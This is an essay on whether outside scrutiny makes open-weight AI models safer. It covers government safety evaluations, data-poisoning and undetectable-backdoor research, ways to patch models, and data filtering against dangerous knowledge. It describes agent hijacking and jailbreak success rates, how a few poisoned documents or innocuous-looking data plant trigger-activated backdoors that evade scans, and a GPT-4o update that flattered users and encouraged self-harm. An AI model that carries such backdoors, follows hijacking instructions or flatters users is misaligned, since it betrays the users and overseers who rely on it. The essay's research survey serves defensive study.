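CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. Some tests ran the models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email. In a simulated workplace, agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents using leading US models to follow an attacker's instructions. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models.

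CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese state narratives as US models, though the underlying rates are lower than this ratio might suggest. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that on one set of questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for US models.

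A newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did better on some of these tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that testers tried 31 publicly known ways of hijacking an agent and none worked. The model also refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building an exploit without any stated malicious purpose. The non-profit SaferAI likewise found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking and risky biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Testing only openly malicious requests would have made the safeguards look much stronger than they were.

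Most of these tests consist of sending prompts, so CAISI could have run them through the developers' online services. Having the weights let it run the Chinese models on its own servers instead. It then knew more exactly what it was testing, because the developers' services could not add any filters, and the developers could not see its questions. CAISI also checked its set-up for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 by reproducing scores that their developers had published.

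In the safeguard tests, the US models ran with their companies' filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 ran without one. The comparison reasonably reflects what users would encounter, because nobody who runs an open-weight model has to add a filter, but it is weaker evidence about the models themselves.

CAISI also has a political interest in the results. The US commerce secretary presented the DeepSeek evaluation as clear evidence that "American AI dominates". Sceptics can download the same models and run their own tests, which is an advantage of open weights. But they can't repeat the whole evaluation, because CAISI keeps its hijacking and safeguard tests private.

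Testers who work in different languages can find different flaws. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Raymond made the same point about software testers, who find different faults because they use a program in different ways.

This benefit doesn't depend on open weights, since a popular closed model also has many different users. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, for example, outsiders found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* recounts.

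### What the missing training data hides

CrowdStrike's researchers could show that DeepSeek-R1 has a bias but not why. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the researchers suggest that training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with negative qualities. If so, the insecure code would be an accidental case of emergent misalignment. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because DeepSeek hasn't published its training data.

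Most open-weight models are released without their original training data, including all eight model families that Miller and colleagues studied. This makes it hard for outsiders to trace a flaw to its cause. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the harmless example of some models' overuse of the word "delve". The habit may come from training text in formal Nigerian English, but outsiders can only make an educated guess. A programmer who finds a bug in open-source software can usually work out much more about its cause.

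*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sorts research questions by the access they require. Weights are enough for testing a model, comparing it with others, and answering many questions about its internals. To study how the training data shaped the model, researchers often also need the data itself or copies of the model saved during training. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't reproduce a model's training from its weights alone.

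Missing training data mainly makes the cause of an ordinary flaw harder to find. It is a more serious problem for detecting a deliberate attack, because the data may contain the only visible trace of it.

### Poisoned training data

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can therefore plant documents that teach a model a backdoor, an attack known as data poisoning. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data. If so, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text.

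In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attack needed no more documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text.

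Gibberish is easy to notice and does little harm, and a model with 13 billion weights is small by current standards. But Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a Llama model to answer harmful requests only after a trigger phrase. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. In another experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor, so later training may remove some attacks by accident.

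That second experiment also shows what full openness allows. It used Pythia, whose developers had published the training code and copies of the model saved throughout training. Souly and colleagues could therefore restart the training halfway through, add poisoned text, and see what changed, which nobody outside DeepSeek could do with R1.

But publishing the data wouldn't necessarily expose an attack, because poisoned data can look harmless when examined alone. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) took a model that always answered in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model that trained only on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy that trained on both sets answered in German 72 percent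 of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

A simple statistical model suggests why. In the poisoned examples, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with German. Training tends to link German to the task. The test questions mention Michael but don't involve the task, so the language model answers in English. The clean examples contain the task but no German, so training with them links German to the name instead.

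Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in several other settings:

| Trained model | Behaviour after the trigger | Poisoned data only | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma-3-4b | Answers in German | 0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Writes like a 19th-century person | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Small image classifier | Reads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

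A developer who trains a test model on each new dataset separately and checks it for bad behaviour could therefore approve every dataset and still produce a model with a backdoor. The experiments showed this only in small models, and the effect on dangerous behaviour was modest.

### Can a scan rule out a backdoor?

No existing scan can certify that a large model has no backdoor, and guessing the trigger takes far too long. A trigger of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 125 trillion possibilities, and a tester who tried a thousand every second would need about 4,000 years to try them all. CrowdStrike needed only 121 versions of its tasks because it had a good idea of which words to try.

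A prompt that is close to a backdoor's trigger may or may not reveal the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled the trigger, their models almost always behaved normally. In one experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a prompt that only roughly matched the trigger produced part of the bad behaviour. A search that starts from near misses could find the second kind of backdoor much more easily than the first.

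White-box methods can avoid guessing by looking for suspicious patterns in a model's weights or activations. Schreiber and Goldstein cite one that compares the changes fine-tuning makes to the weights with a pattern known to accompany misalignment. It can detect emergent misalignment without asking the model any questions, but researchers have tested it only on models with about 7 billion weights, and they need to know what pattern to look for.

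There are mathematical limits to what any scan could achieve. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved two results about a dishonest trainer who sells a model to a customer. The first applies when customers can only send the model inputs. The trainer adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and any input with a valid signature sets off the backdoor. To find such an input, customers would have to break the signature scheme, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. This works for any kind of model.

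The second result concerns customers who have all the weights and even the training data. It covers a simple type of network in which the trainer draws the first set of weights at random and never changes them. A dishonest trainer draws these weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern, and can then use the pattern to change the network's answer by making a tiny change to the input. To tell the two distributions apart, someone who doesn't know the pattern would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. If they are right, no practical test for the backdoor can do noticeably better than guessing.

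The second proof depends on that belief, on the trainer's control over the random numbers, and on the network's simple design. It doesn't cover the much more complicated networks behind current language models. It shows that a skilled attacker could make some undetectable backdoors, not that all backdoors are undetectable. That still rules out a method that would find every backdoor in every network, and it would be surprising if large, complicated networks were easier to check than small, simple ones.

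Open release also creates more opportunities to plant a backdoor. Several people may modify and redistribute an open-weight model, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that any of them could add harmful behaviour. In a similar case, a stranger gained control of XZ Utils, a project that others trusted. Unlike a well-known developer, an anonymous account that releases a derivative model has no reputation to protect, and it lacks the large user base in which somebody might notice a problem.

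### Partial inspection compared with none

Developers also train closed models on text from the web, so these models can contain the same backdoors, and outsiders have even less chance of finding them. The first proof by Goldwasser and her colleagues applies to anyone who can only send prompts, which includes most people who test closed models. A tester with the weights might notice the added components that check the signature.

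However, the developer of a closed model can also inspect it, and has the training data as well as the weights. Releasing the weights therefore adds outside reviewers who know less about the model than the company's staff. These reviewers are most useful for finding flaws that the company has no reason to look for or would prefer not to publish. For example, DeepSeek was unlikely to announce that its model wrote worse code for Tibetans.

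Research on open models also helps protect people who use closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that developers of closed models frequently adopt safety techniques that originated with open-weight models, and *Position* says they have adopted several tools that researchers first tried on Llama. Some flaws occur in both kinds of model. For example, emergent misalignment affects both the closed GPT-4o and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1.

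This is a good argument for releasing some models, but not necessarily the most capable ones. If findings on small models apply to large ones, researchers can do much of their work on models too weak to be dangerous, as *Position* proposes. Emergent misalignment gives some reason to doubt that the findings will apply, because fine-tuning on insecure code caused it consistently only in very large models. Medium-sized models may be enough for related research, though. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study of fine-tuning on medical data, in which a 32-billion-weight Qwen model gave misaligned answers about 42 percent of the time and an 8-billion-weight version did so at most 9 percent of the time.

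## Do fixes reach the people who run an open model?

Fixes reach some of the people who run an open-weight model, but nobody can make sure they reach the rest. Outsiders correct the small, readable files that come with a model. A flaw in the weights is much harder to repair, and a developer who repairs it can't update the copies that people have already downloaded, fine-tuned and passed on. This is a problem even for flaws that users want fixed, such as a bias or a backdoor, and it is worse when they don't want the fix.

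### A fix for OpenSSL

On 21 December 2025, Luigino Camastra of the security company Aisle reported a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption library that had contained Heartbleed. A function that opens a type of file usually holding private keys didn't check whether part of the file was missing, so a program opening a malformed file could crash. OpenSSL (2026) rated the flaw low severity because an attacker would have to get a malformed file to a program that processes such files. Camastra also wrote the fix, which OpenSSL's developers released on 27 January 2026, 37 days after the report.

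*USN-7980-1* lists corrected packages for current releases of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. The companion notice for older releases, *USN-7980-2* (2026), has the same date as OpenSSL's announcement. According to Ubuntu's *Security updates*, desktop and server installations since version 18.04 have included a program that applies security updates every day. The owner of an Ubuntu machine could therefore have received the fix within days without hearing of the flaw.

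OpenSSL's developers told users of the 3.0 series to upgrade to version 3.0.19, but Ubuntu 24.04 kept version 3.0.13 and added the fixes to it. Ubuntu could do this because a software fix is usually a small change in a known place, which a programmer can copy into an older version.

Outsiders at Aisle reported all ten flaws in the January announcement, and wrote or helped write the fixes for five of them. But the fixes didn't reach everyone. OpenSSL's developers gave fixes for their two oldest versions only to paying customers, and programs that include their own copy of OpenSSL don't benefit when Ubuntu updates the shared one. Many people also install patches late. Still, somebody is responsible for each step from the report to the update, and the last step needs no action from the user.

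### A fix for Phi-4

The closest equivalent for an open-weight model is the case of Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion weights that Microsoft put on Hugging Face in January 2025. Daniel and Michael Han of Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning tools, soon found four bugs in it. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a special token when its answer is complete. One bug was that Phi-4's settings named the wrong token for this, so stray markers appeared at the end of answers. In *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, Willison recognised this as the cause of odd endings he had seen in his own experiments.

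The Hans published corrected copies of the model and sent Microsoft a pull request, a proposed change that a project's owners can review and merge. The discussion under *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai* shows that Microsoft's staff tested the change before merging it. In *Request to fix bugs quicker next time*, a user thanked them but complained that the merge had taken almost a month. By then, the user wrote, many people had a faulty version and "will probably never update it".

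As a side effect, the repair could keep Phi-4 from stopping after a correct answer. A later proposal on the model's Hugging Face page would address this by restoring the original token as a second stop signal.

Still, outsiders found real bugs and the developer accepted their fix, much as happened with OpenSSL. Unsloth reports similar work with Google on Gemma and with Meta on Llama. Some users would have received Microsoft's correction automatically, because a program that loads a model from Hugging Face by name normally fetches the current files unless the programmer has specified a version. People who had saved a copy elsewhere or converted it to another format had to notice the correction and download the model again.

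But the corrections that Microsoft merged changed settings in text files that a programmer can read, not the weights. CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code for customers in Tibet is a much harder case. Anyone with the weights could test for that flaw, but nobody could send DeepSeek a corrected set of weights and explain why it would work, so the process fails before there is a fix to deliver.

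### Why outsiders can't send in better weights

Nobel and colleagues argue that open-source development depends on two practices, neither of which transfers to models released without their training data. One is the pull request, in which a contributor proposes a change. Intel and AMD, for example, maintain the parts of the Linux kernel that support their own chips, and regularly submit improvements that every user of those chips receives. To propose a change with confidence, a contributor must be able to predict what it will do. Nobel and colleagues think that for a model, this would require understanding and experimenting with the training data.

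The second practice is forking, which means copying a project and developing it separately. Apple was able to build Darwin, the system underneath macOS and iOS, partly from the open-source Berkeley Software Distribution because it had the source code and not just the finished programs. Nobel and colleagues say nobody outside Meta could have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3 this way, because the weights aren't enough to retrain the model or change its basic design. They compare the weights to a cake, from which nobody can work out all the ingredients and exactly how the baker combined them. Outsiders who find a deep flaw may have to ask the original developer to fix it, as they would with a closed model.

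A fork of an open model can go well beyond minor adjustments. DeepSeek trained a Llama model on R1's answers, without any of Meta's data, and the resulting model reasons quite differently from the original. But without the original data, a fork's maker can't find the training examples that caused a flaw, remove them, and retrain the model.

Publishing the data wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Anyone with a laptop can fix a typo in OpenSSL, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so few outsiders could afford to retrain one even with the full recipe.

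Changes to weights are also hard to review and combine. When programmers fix bugs in different parts of a program, its maintainers can read each change and usually merge them all. But if ten researchers each fine-tune a copy of a model to remove one flaw, each may alter billions of the same numbers. The developer can test the ten results but can't read them, and merging them may lose some of the repairs. Nobel and colleagues add that outsiders would have to redo their changes whenever the underlying model advances.

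### Ways to repair a model

The obvious way for outsiders to repair a model is to fine-tune it further. To correct the bias that CrowdStrike found, they could train DeepSeek-R1 on many examples of secure code written for customers in Tibet. They would then have to check that the fix wasn't limited to prompts containing the word "Tibet", and that nothing else had become worse.

The second check matters because fine-tuning can damage safeguards by accident. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) examined models fine-tuned on data from several practical fields and found that ordinary features of that data, including prompt length, sentiment and variety of vocabulary, affected how well the safeguards held up. A programmer who changes one line of OpenSSL can also break something else, but can at least see which other code uses that line.

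A smaller repair leaves the weights unchanged. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers typically release major new versions only once or twice a year, and proposes a patch for the time in between. A language model first turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-2-7B. The patch is 50 extra lists that go in front of every prompt and don't correspond to any real words. It adds 204,800 numbers, or about 0.003 percent of the model's size.

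To make the patch, a developer needs a second model that doesn't have the flaw. Training adjusts the 50 lists in two stages:

1. The flawed model learns to imitate the safer model's answers.
2. It then learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from the safer model and one from the flawed model without the patch, to prefer the safer one. The developer discards pairs in which the difference is small or the better answer is still unsafe.

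The first stage alone improved safety only a little, and the second stage alone made the writing worse. With both stages, the patched models came close to the safer models on toxic language and gender bias. A plain instruction such as "Generate safe responses" made little difference. Arif and colleagues trained a patch using only the safer model's answers, so a developer could train one to imitate a closed model.

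This is the closest thing to a software patch for a model's behaviour, and the results are encouraging for flaws that people can easily describe and measure. But the tests used fairly small models, many with 7 or 8 billion weights, and the method needs a model that already behaves correctly. The method would help little against a backdoor with an unknown trigger, because the developer wouldn't know which prompts to train on. Users also have to obtain the patch and run it with every prompt.

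External filters are easier to update. A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that checks prompts or answers and blocks what it recognises as harmful. The Next Web describes Shieldstral, an open-weight filter from the French company Mistral that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. One filter can protect many different models, and its owner can improve it without changing any of them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* calls such filters very valuable but trivial to switch off.

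Being able to switch a filter off isn't a serious drawback for users who want protection. A larger limitation is that a filter catches only what it can detect. It may stop an openly hateful answer but would probably miss a subtle vulnerability in a long program, particularly if it can't compare that program with the one the model would have written for someone else.

The most thorough fix is a corrected next release, where the developer can change the training data as well as the weights. This can take many months, and the new model will also differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the flaw. A company that has fine-tuned the old version must then repeat its own training and tests on the new one. By contrast, Ubuntu spared its users most of this work when it added the OpenSSL fix to version 3.0.13.

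### Old copies and inherited flaws

A fix helps only the people who install it. No one has counted how many people still run a flawed version of a model after its developer has released a corrected one, but three recent studies of related questions suggest that updates would spread slowly.

Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, examined 310 open-source projects that use open models. They compared 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases and looked for changes to the models and to the ordinary software libraries that each project used:

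| | Models | Libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Releases with any change | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Changes that were additions | 89% | 38% |
| Changes that were removals | 8% | 23% |
| Changes that were replacements | 3% | 0.3% |
| Changes that were version updates | Not counted | 39% |

Projects mostly add new models and keep the old ones. Among projects whose collections grew, the typical one ended with twice as many models as it started with. A project that adopted a flawed model would probably still contain it several releases later.

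That doesn't show that the programmers ignored available fixes, because there was often nothing to update to. OpenSSL publishes corrections regularly, whereas many models may never get a corrected version. The study would also tend to miss corrections that developers made under the same model name, as Microsoft did with Phi-4.

*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that people fail to update. Ollama is a program that runs open-weight models on a user's own machine. Every day for a year from February 2025, the researchers scanned the internet for machines on which anyone could reach Ollama, and recorded which version each was running. For each of five known vulnerabilities, they tracked the machines that lacked the fix. By the end of the study, only 0.43 to 2.90 percent of these machines had upgraded, and 30 to 65 percent had disappeared from the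 scans.

In the two months after Ollama fixed one vulnerability, the share of machines with an older version fell from 61 to 41 percent. It fell mainly because old machines disappeared and new ones appeared with a newer version, rather than because users patched. Some of the new machines were also out of date. The most common version over the whole year dated from 2024 and had a vulnerability that could let attackers run their own code.

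These figures concern the program that runs the models, not the weights. They probably overstate how often users in general neglect updates, since a careful owner wouldn't normally leave Ollama open to the whole internet, and a machine that changed its address would have counted as a disappearance even if its owner had upgraded. But updating Ollama is much easier than replacing a model and testing the replacement, so I wouldn't expect these owners to update the weights any faster. The pattern also suggests that the people who benefit from a fix are those installing the software for the first time.

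Fixes also have to reach derivative models, which are made by fine-tuning the original. A derivative of a flawed model starts with the same flaws, and further training may or may not remove them. When the original developer publishes a correction, the maker of each derivative has to hear of it, repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model, and persuade users to switch. A hobbyist who uploaded a derivative two years ago may no longer maintain it.

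Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security company's scanner had flagged. The flaws were mainly in the model files rather than in the models' behavior. Many model files use a format called pickle, which can make a computer run hidden commands when it loads the file. A newer format, safetensors, avoids this. Programmers had used 3,757 of the flagged models in public code in more than 5,000 projects. Nguyen and colleagues looked at recurring patterns in the code that loaded these models and found no sign that programmers checked where a model came from or made it safe first.

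The flagged models had at least 419 derivatives, and the scanner had flagged 43 of these too. The number with inherited flaws is probably higher. One flagged model, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, had 24 derivatives, and only four had moved to the safer format. Nobody had scanned most of the others. A warning on the original model's page doesn't appear on its derivatives' pages, so a user who downloads a derivative may never see it.

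Converting a file to a safer format is simple and doesn't change what the model does. If the makers of most derivatives haven't even done that, they are unlikely to repeat weeks of fine-tuning to remove a bias.

There is less evidence on how flaws in behaviour spread. The smaller version of R1, which started as a Llama model, often had stronger biases than R1 itself. This suggests that a model can pick up a flaw from another model's answers. Derivatives can also lose safeguards that the original had. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organisations may reuse other people's fine-tuned models without repeating the original safety training, and often don't know exactly how the supplier trained them. It proposes a patch that the user of such a model can apply without further training. Users wouldn't have to wait for the supplier, but each organisation would still have to know that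 it needed the patch.

Developers don't always keep their own copies of a model consistent. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) describes cases in which developers updated a model's files on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub at different times or without coordination. They also updated different variants of the same model this way. A user who checks only one of the two sites could miss a fix.

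### Updates to closed models

A company that hosts a closed model can replace it for everyone at once. When outsiders found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, for example, OpenAI put the previous version back. Both the 2025 and 2026 editions of the *International AI Safety Report* point out that developers of open-weight models can offer a corrected version but can't guarantee that anyone will adopt it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* observes that OpenAI couldn't have done what it did with GPT-4o for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

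This advantage comes from hosting the model, not from keeping its weights secret. Many people use open-weight models through an online service, and the company that runs the service can update the model or its filters for all of them. For instance, Z.ai can protect people who use GLM-5.2 on its servers, but not those who run the weights themselves. Customers of such a service benefit from both outside scrutiny of the weights and central updates, but only if the host follows the research and acts on it.

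The first *International AI Safety Report* also argues in defense of open weights that more researchers can study them and so help correct more flaws in future releases. This seems to me the most plausible way for the many-eyes argument to work for models. Outsiders examine one version, the developer learns from what they find, and people who download the next version benefit. Those who keep the old version, or a derivative of it, may get only a published description of its flaws.

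Fixes to closed models are also partial, and The Next Web reports that researchers still find failures in the safeguards of leading ones. A central update can also make a model worse. OpenAI corrected GPT-4o for everyone, but it had also given everyone the flawed update. Users of a closed model may see its answers change without knowing why, and they usually can't keep the earlier version for long. Some companies let programmers choose a dated version, but they retire these too.

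A hospital that runs an open-weight model can test a corrected version on its own cases before switching, and keep the old one if the fix causes new errors. The Phi-4 fix shows why this is worth doing, because it removed the stray markers but sometimes left the model unable to stop generating text. But the hospital needs staff who hear about the fix and know how to test it. Without them, it would probably be safer with a model that somebody else updates.

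## Can a dangerous capability be patched after release?

Developers can't remove a dangerous capability from copies of a model that other people already have. They can publish a weaker version, but anyone who wants to misuse the model will keep the old one. This is the main objection to applying the many-eyes argument to AI. Supporters of open weights reply that a release may add little to what attackers can already do, that thieves or imitators can copy closed models, and that open models soon catch up. Each of these points weakens the case for keeping some weights closed, though none of them makes a release reversible.

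### Flaws and capabilities

The Heartbleed bug could make OpenSSL leak passwords, which nobody running the software wanted. When the developers fixed it, installing the patch protected those users and their customers. Some were slow to install it, but they had no reason to refuse.

A model's ability to write working exploits differs from a software bug because it is not a mistake. A security team can use it to find out whether a flaw in its own software is serious, and a criminal can use it to break into somebody else's. If the developer published a version without this ability, criminals would have little reason to install it, because the change would protect their victims and make the model less useful to them.

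Honest users may not want the update either. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that software updates usually improve a program for its user, whereas safety updates often remove something a model could do. An artist who makes nudes with an image generator, for example, has a reason to keep the version that allows them.

Outside reviewers can still discover a dangerous capability months after a model's release, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model. The developer of a closed model can respond by adding a filter or withdrawing the model. If the weights are public, potential victims learn of the danger, but attackers also learn what their copies can do. Even if reviewers found the capability before any attacker did, the public would gain only a warning.

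### The objection step by step

Seger and colleagues gave an early and detailed version of the objection. Its lead author is the same Elizabeth Seger who later called preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. Dario Amodei made several of the same points in his July 2026 statement for Anthropic. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. Some models can, or soon will, help people cause extreme harm, such as a biological attack or the failure of critical infrastructure.
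2. People can remove the safeguards on open weights.
3. Those who want to cause harm have no reason to install an update that makes the model less useful to them.
4. The developer can't recall the copies or see how people use them.
5. For at least some of these harms, other defences would come too late.
6. Developers should therefore find out whether a model is this dangerous before they release its weights, and hold the weights back if it is.

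Hardly anyone disputes the fourth step. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of the open-weight developer Z.ai, describe release as "one-directional" because a company can't close a model after opening it. A developer who waits can still release the model later or keep it closed.

The first step was mostly a forecast in 2023, when Seger and colleagues thought models had arguably not reached the level needed for the most extreme risks. By 2025, Anthropic had taken precautions with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent. Neither company had shown that its model could do this, but the forecast had become much more plausible.

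Step five is the most doubtful, and whether it holds depends on the kind of harm. Amodei worries that a capable model could help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon. He thinks the American COVID-19 vaccine programme showed that a defence would take years even in the best case. Software is a less clear case because defenders can patch the programs that a model would attack.

Seger and colleagues also explain why they expect publication to help attackers more with models than with software. They use five considerations from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe: whether attackers and defenders would have got the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, how many people will look for defences, whether good defences exist, and how easily those defences spread. Seger and colleagues think software does well by these standards because its vulnerabilities are easy to find and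 its patches are simple, complete and often automatic.

This comparison overstates how reliably open-source software gets fixed. Vulnerabilities in leading open-source projects last about four years on average, and in November 2026 more than 4,400 of Anthropic's reports to maintainers had no known patch. The main point still holds, because slow patching of software doesn't make a released model any easier to fix. Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative, because the balance will vary from model to model and defences may improve.

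Accepting this objection doesn't require banning open weights. Seger and colleagues conclude that developers should hold back some highly capable models, "at least initially". Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models wouldn't reduce misuse, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he was responding to accusations that Anthropic wanted to protect itself from competition.

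### Three hard cases

The distinction between flaws and capabilities is not always clear. A failed safeguard is a flaw, because the developer meant the model to refuse and it doesn't. But a fix only helps if whoever is running the model installs it. Suppose users find a way of wording requests that makes an open-weight model give hacking advice. A school that uses the model as a homework tutor would install a corrected version to protect its pupils, but a criminal would keep using the old one, and the correction wouldn't protect their victims. If the model were closed, its developer could correct it for both.

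A published exploit is more like a dangerous capability, since it does harm by working well. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed. Nobody could recall it, and a month later attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world. But Microsoft had released a patch for the underlying vulnerability in March, and defenders who installed it were protected from EternalBlue even though attackers still had copies. Defenders can also patch the vulnerability behind each exploit that a model writes, but the model can then write another exploit.

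Some flaws in ordinary software are also permanent. In 2019 a researcher published checkm8, an exploit for a flaw in the start-up code of iPhones from the 4S to the X. Apple builds that code into the chip and can't change it in phones it has already sold. Owners can buy a newer phone, and fewer of the old ones remain in use each year. But people who are afraid of a model on somebody else's computer can't replace it, and its files don't wear out.

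| Case | Does the person with the copy want a fix? | Can the people at risk protect themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in OpenSSL | Yes | Yes, by updating |
| Flaw in an iPhone's chip | Yes, but none is possible | Yes, by replacing the phone |
| Failed safeguard in a school's model | Yes | Yes, if the school updates |
| Failed safeguard in a criminal's model | No | Only with other defences |
| Exploit for one vulnerability | No | Yes, by patching the target |
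| Model that writes new exploits | No | Partly, by patching one target after another |
| Model that helps make biological weapons | No | Slowly, if at all |

The most dangerous cases are those in which the owner doesn't want a fix and the victims have no good defence of their own. Whether the developer intended the behaviour matters much less.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

If developers can't remove a capability after release, they can try to prevent the model from acquiring it. To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, after removing text related to biological threats from the training data of some of them.

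O'Brien and colleagues' filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for words from a long list, such as "pathogen". More than 90 percent of the documents contain fewer than two of these words and stay in the training data. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then reads the remaining documents and removes those it classifies as dangerous. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing power as training. For the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more listed words, 8 to 9 percent of the total.

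To measure the effect safely, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The questions have four options, so guessing should score 25 percent, but choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, though they matched the unfiltered model on other subjects.

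The more important test was whether somebody could put the knowledge back, so O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either.

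Most safeguards are added after the main training and suppress things the model has already learned, so a little more training can bring that knowledge back. Filtering the training data probably lasts longer because the model would have to learn the subject from the beginning.

This is the best evidence that a developer can release weights and still withhold a capability, but it has serious limits. The models were small, couldn't hold a conversation, and answered questions about facts, whereas a real attack would need practical skills. O'Brien and colleagues also say that 10,000 steps isn't many in absolute terms, since anyone able to do a hundred could probably do more. They suspect that good training material would be harder to get. The collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and dangerous material might need more expertise. Nobody knows how much of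 an obstacle this would be.

Filtered models can also use information they are given. In another test, O'Brien and colleagues included a summary of the relevant scientific paper with each question, and the filtered models answered well. A person who can find the right paper may not need much help from a model. But experts are better than novices at finding and using such papers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that nobody has directly tested whether large models that lack knowledge of a subject are worse at searching for information about it.

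O'Brien and colleagues tried going further by teaching models false biology, but this didn't work. Training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models became familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering seems to suit specialised knowledge better than general tendencies. Facts about a virus come from a small share of the training text, but a model can be abusive without knowing anything unusual. In other experiments, removing toxic text didn't reliably make models harder to misuse. Results also differ between projects. *Open Technical Problems* cites a study in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The paper's list of unsolved problems includes how to remove a harmful skill that is closely tied to a useful one, as attacking software is to defending it.

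### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried to reduce that skill in a leading open-weight model. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Moonshot announced the model in October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the tasks on which the model practised by trial and error, but kept general programming.

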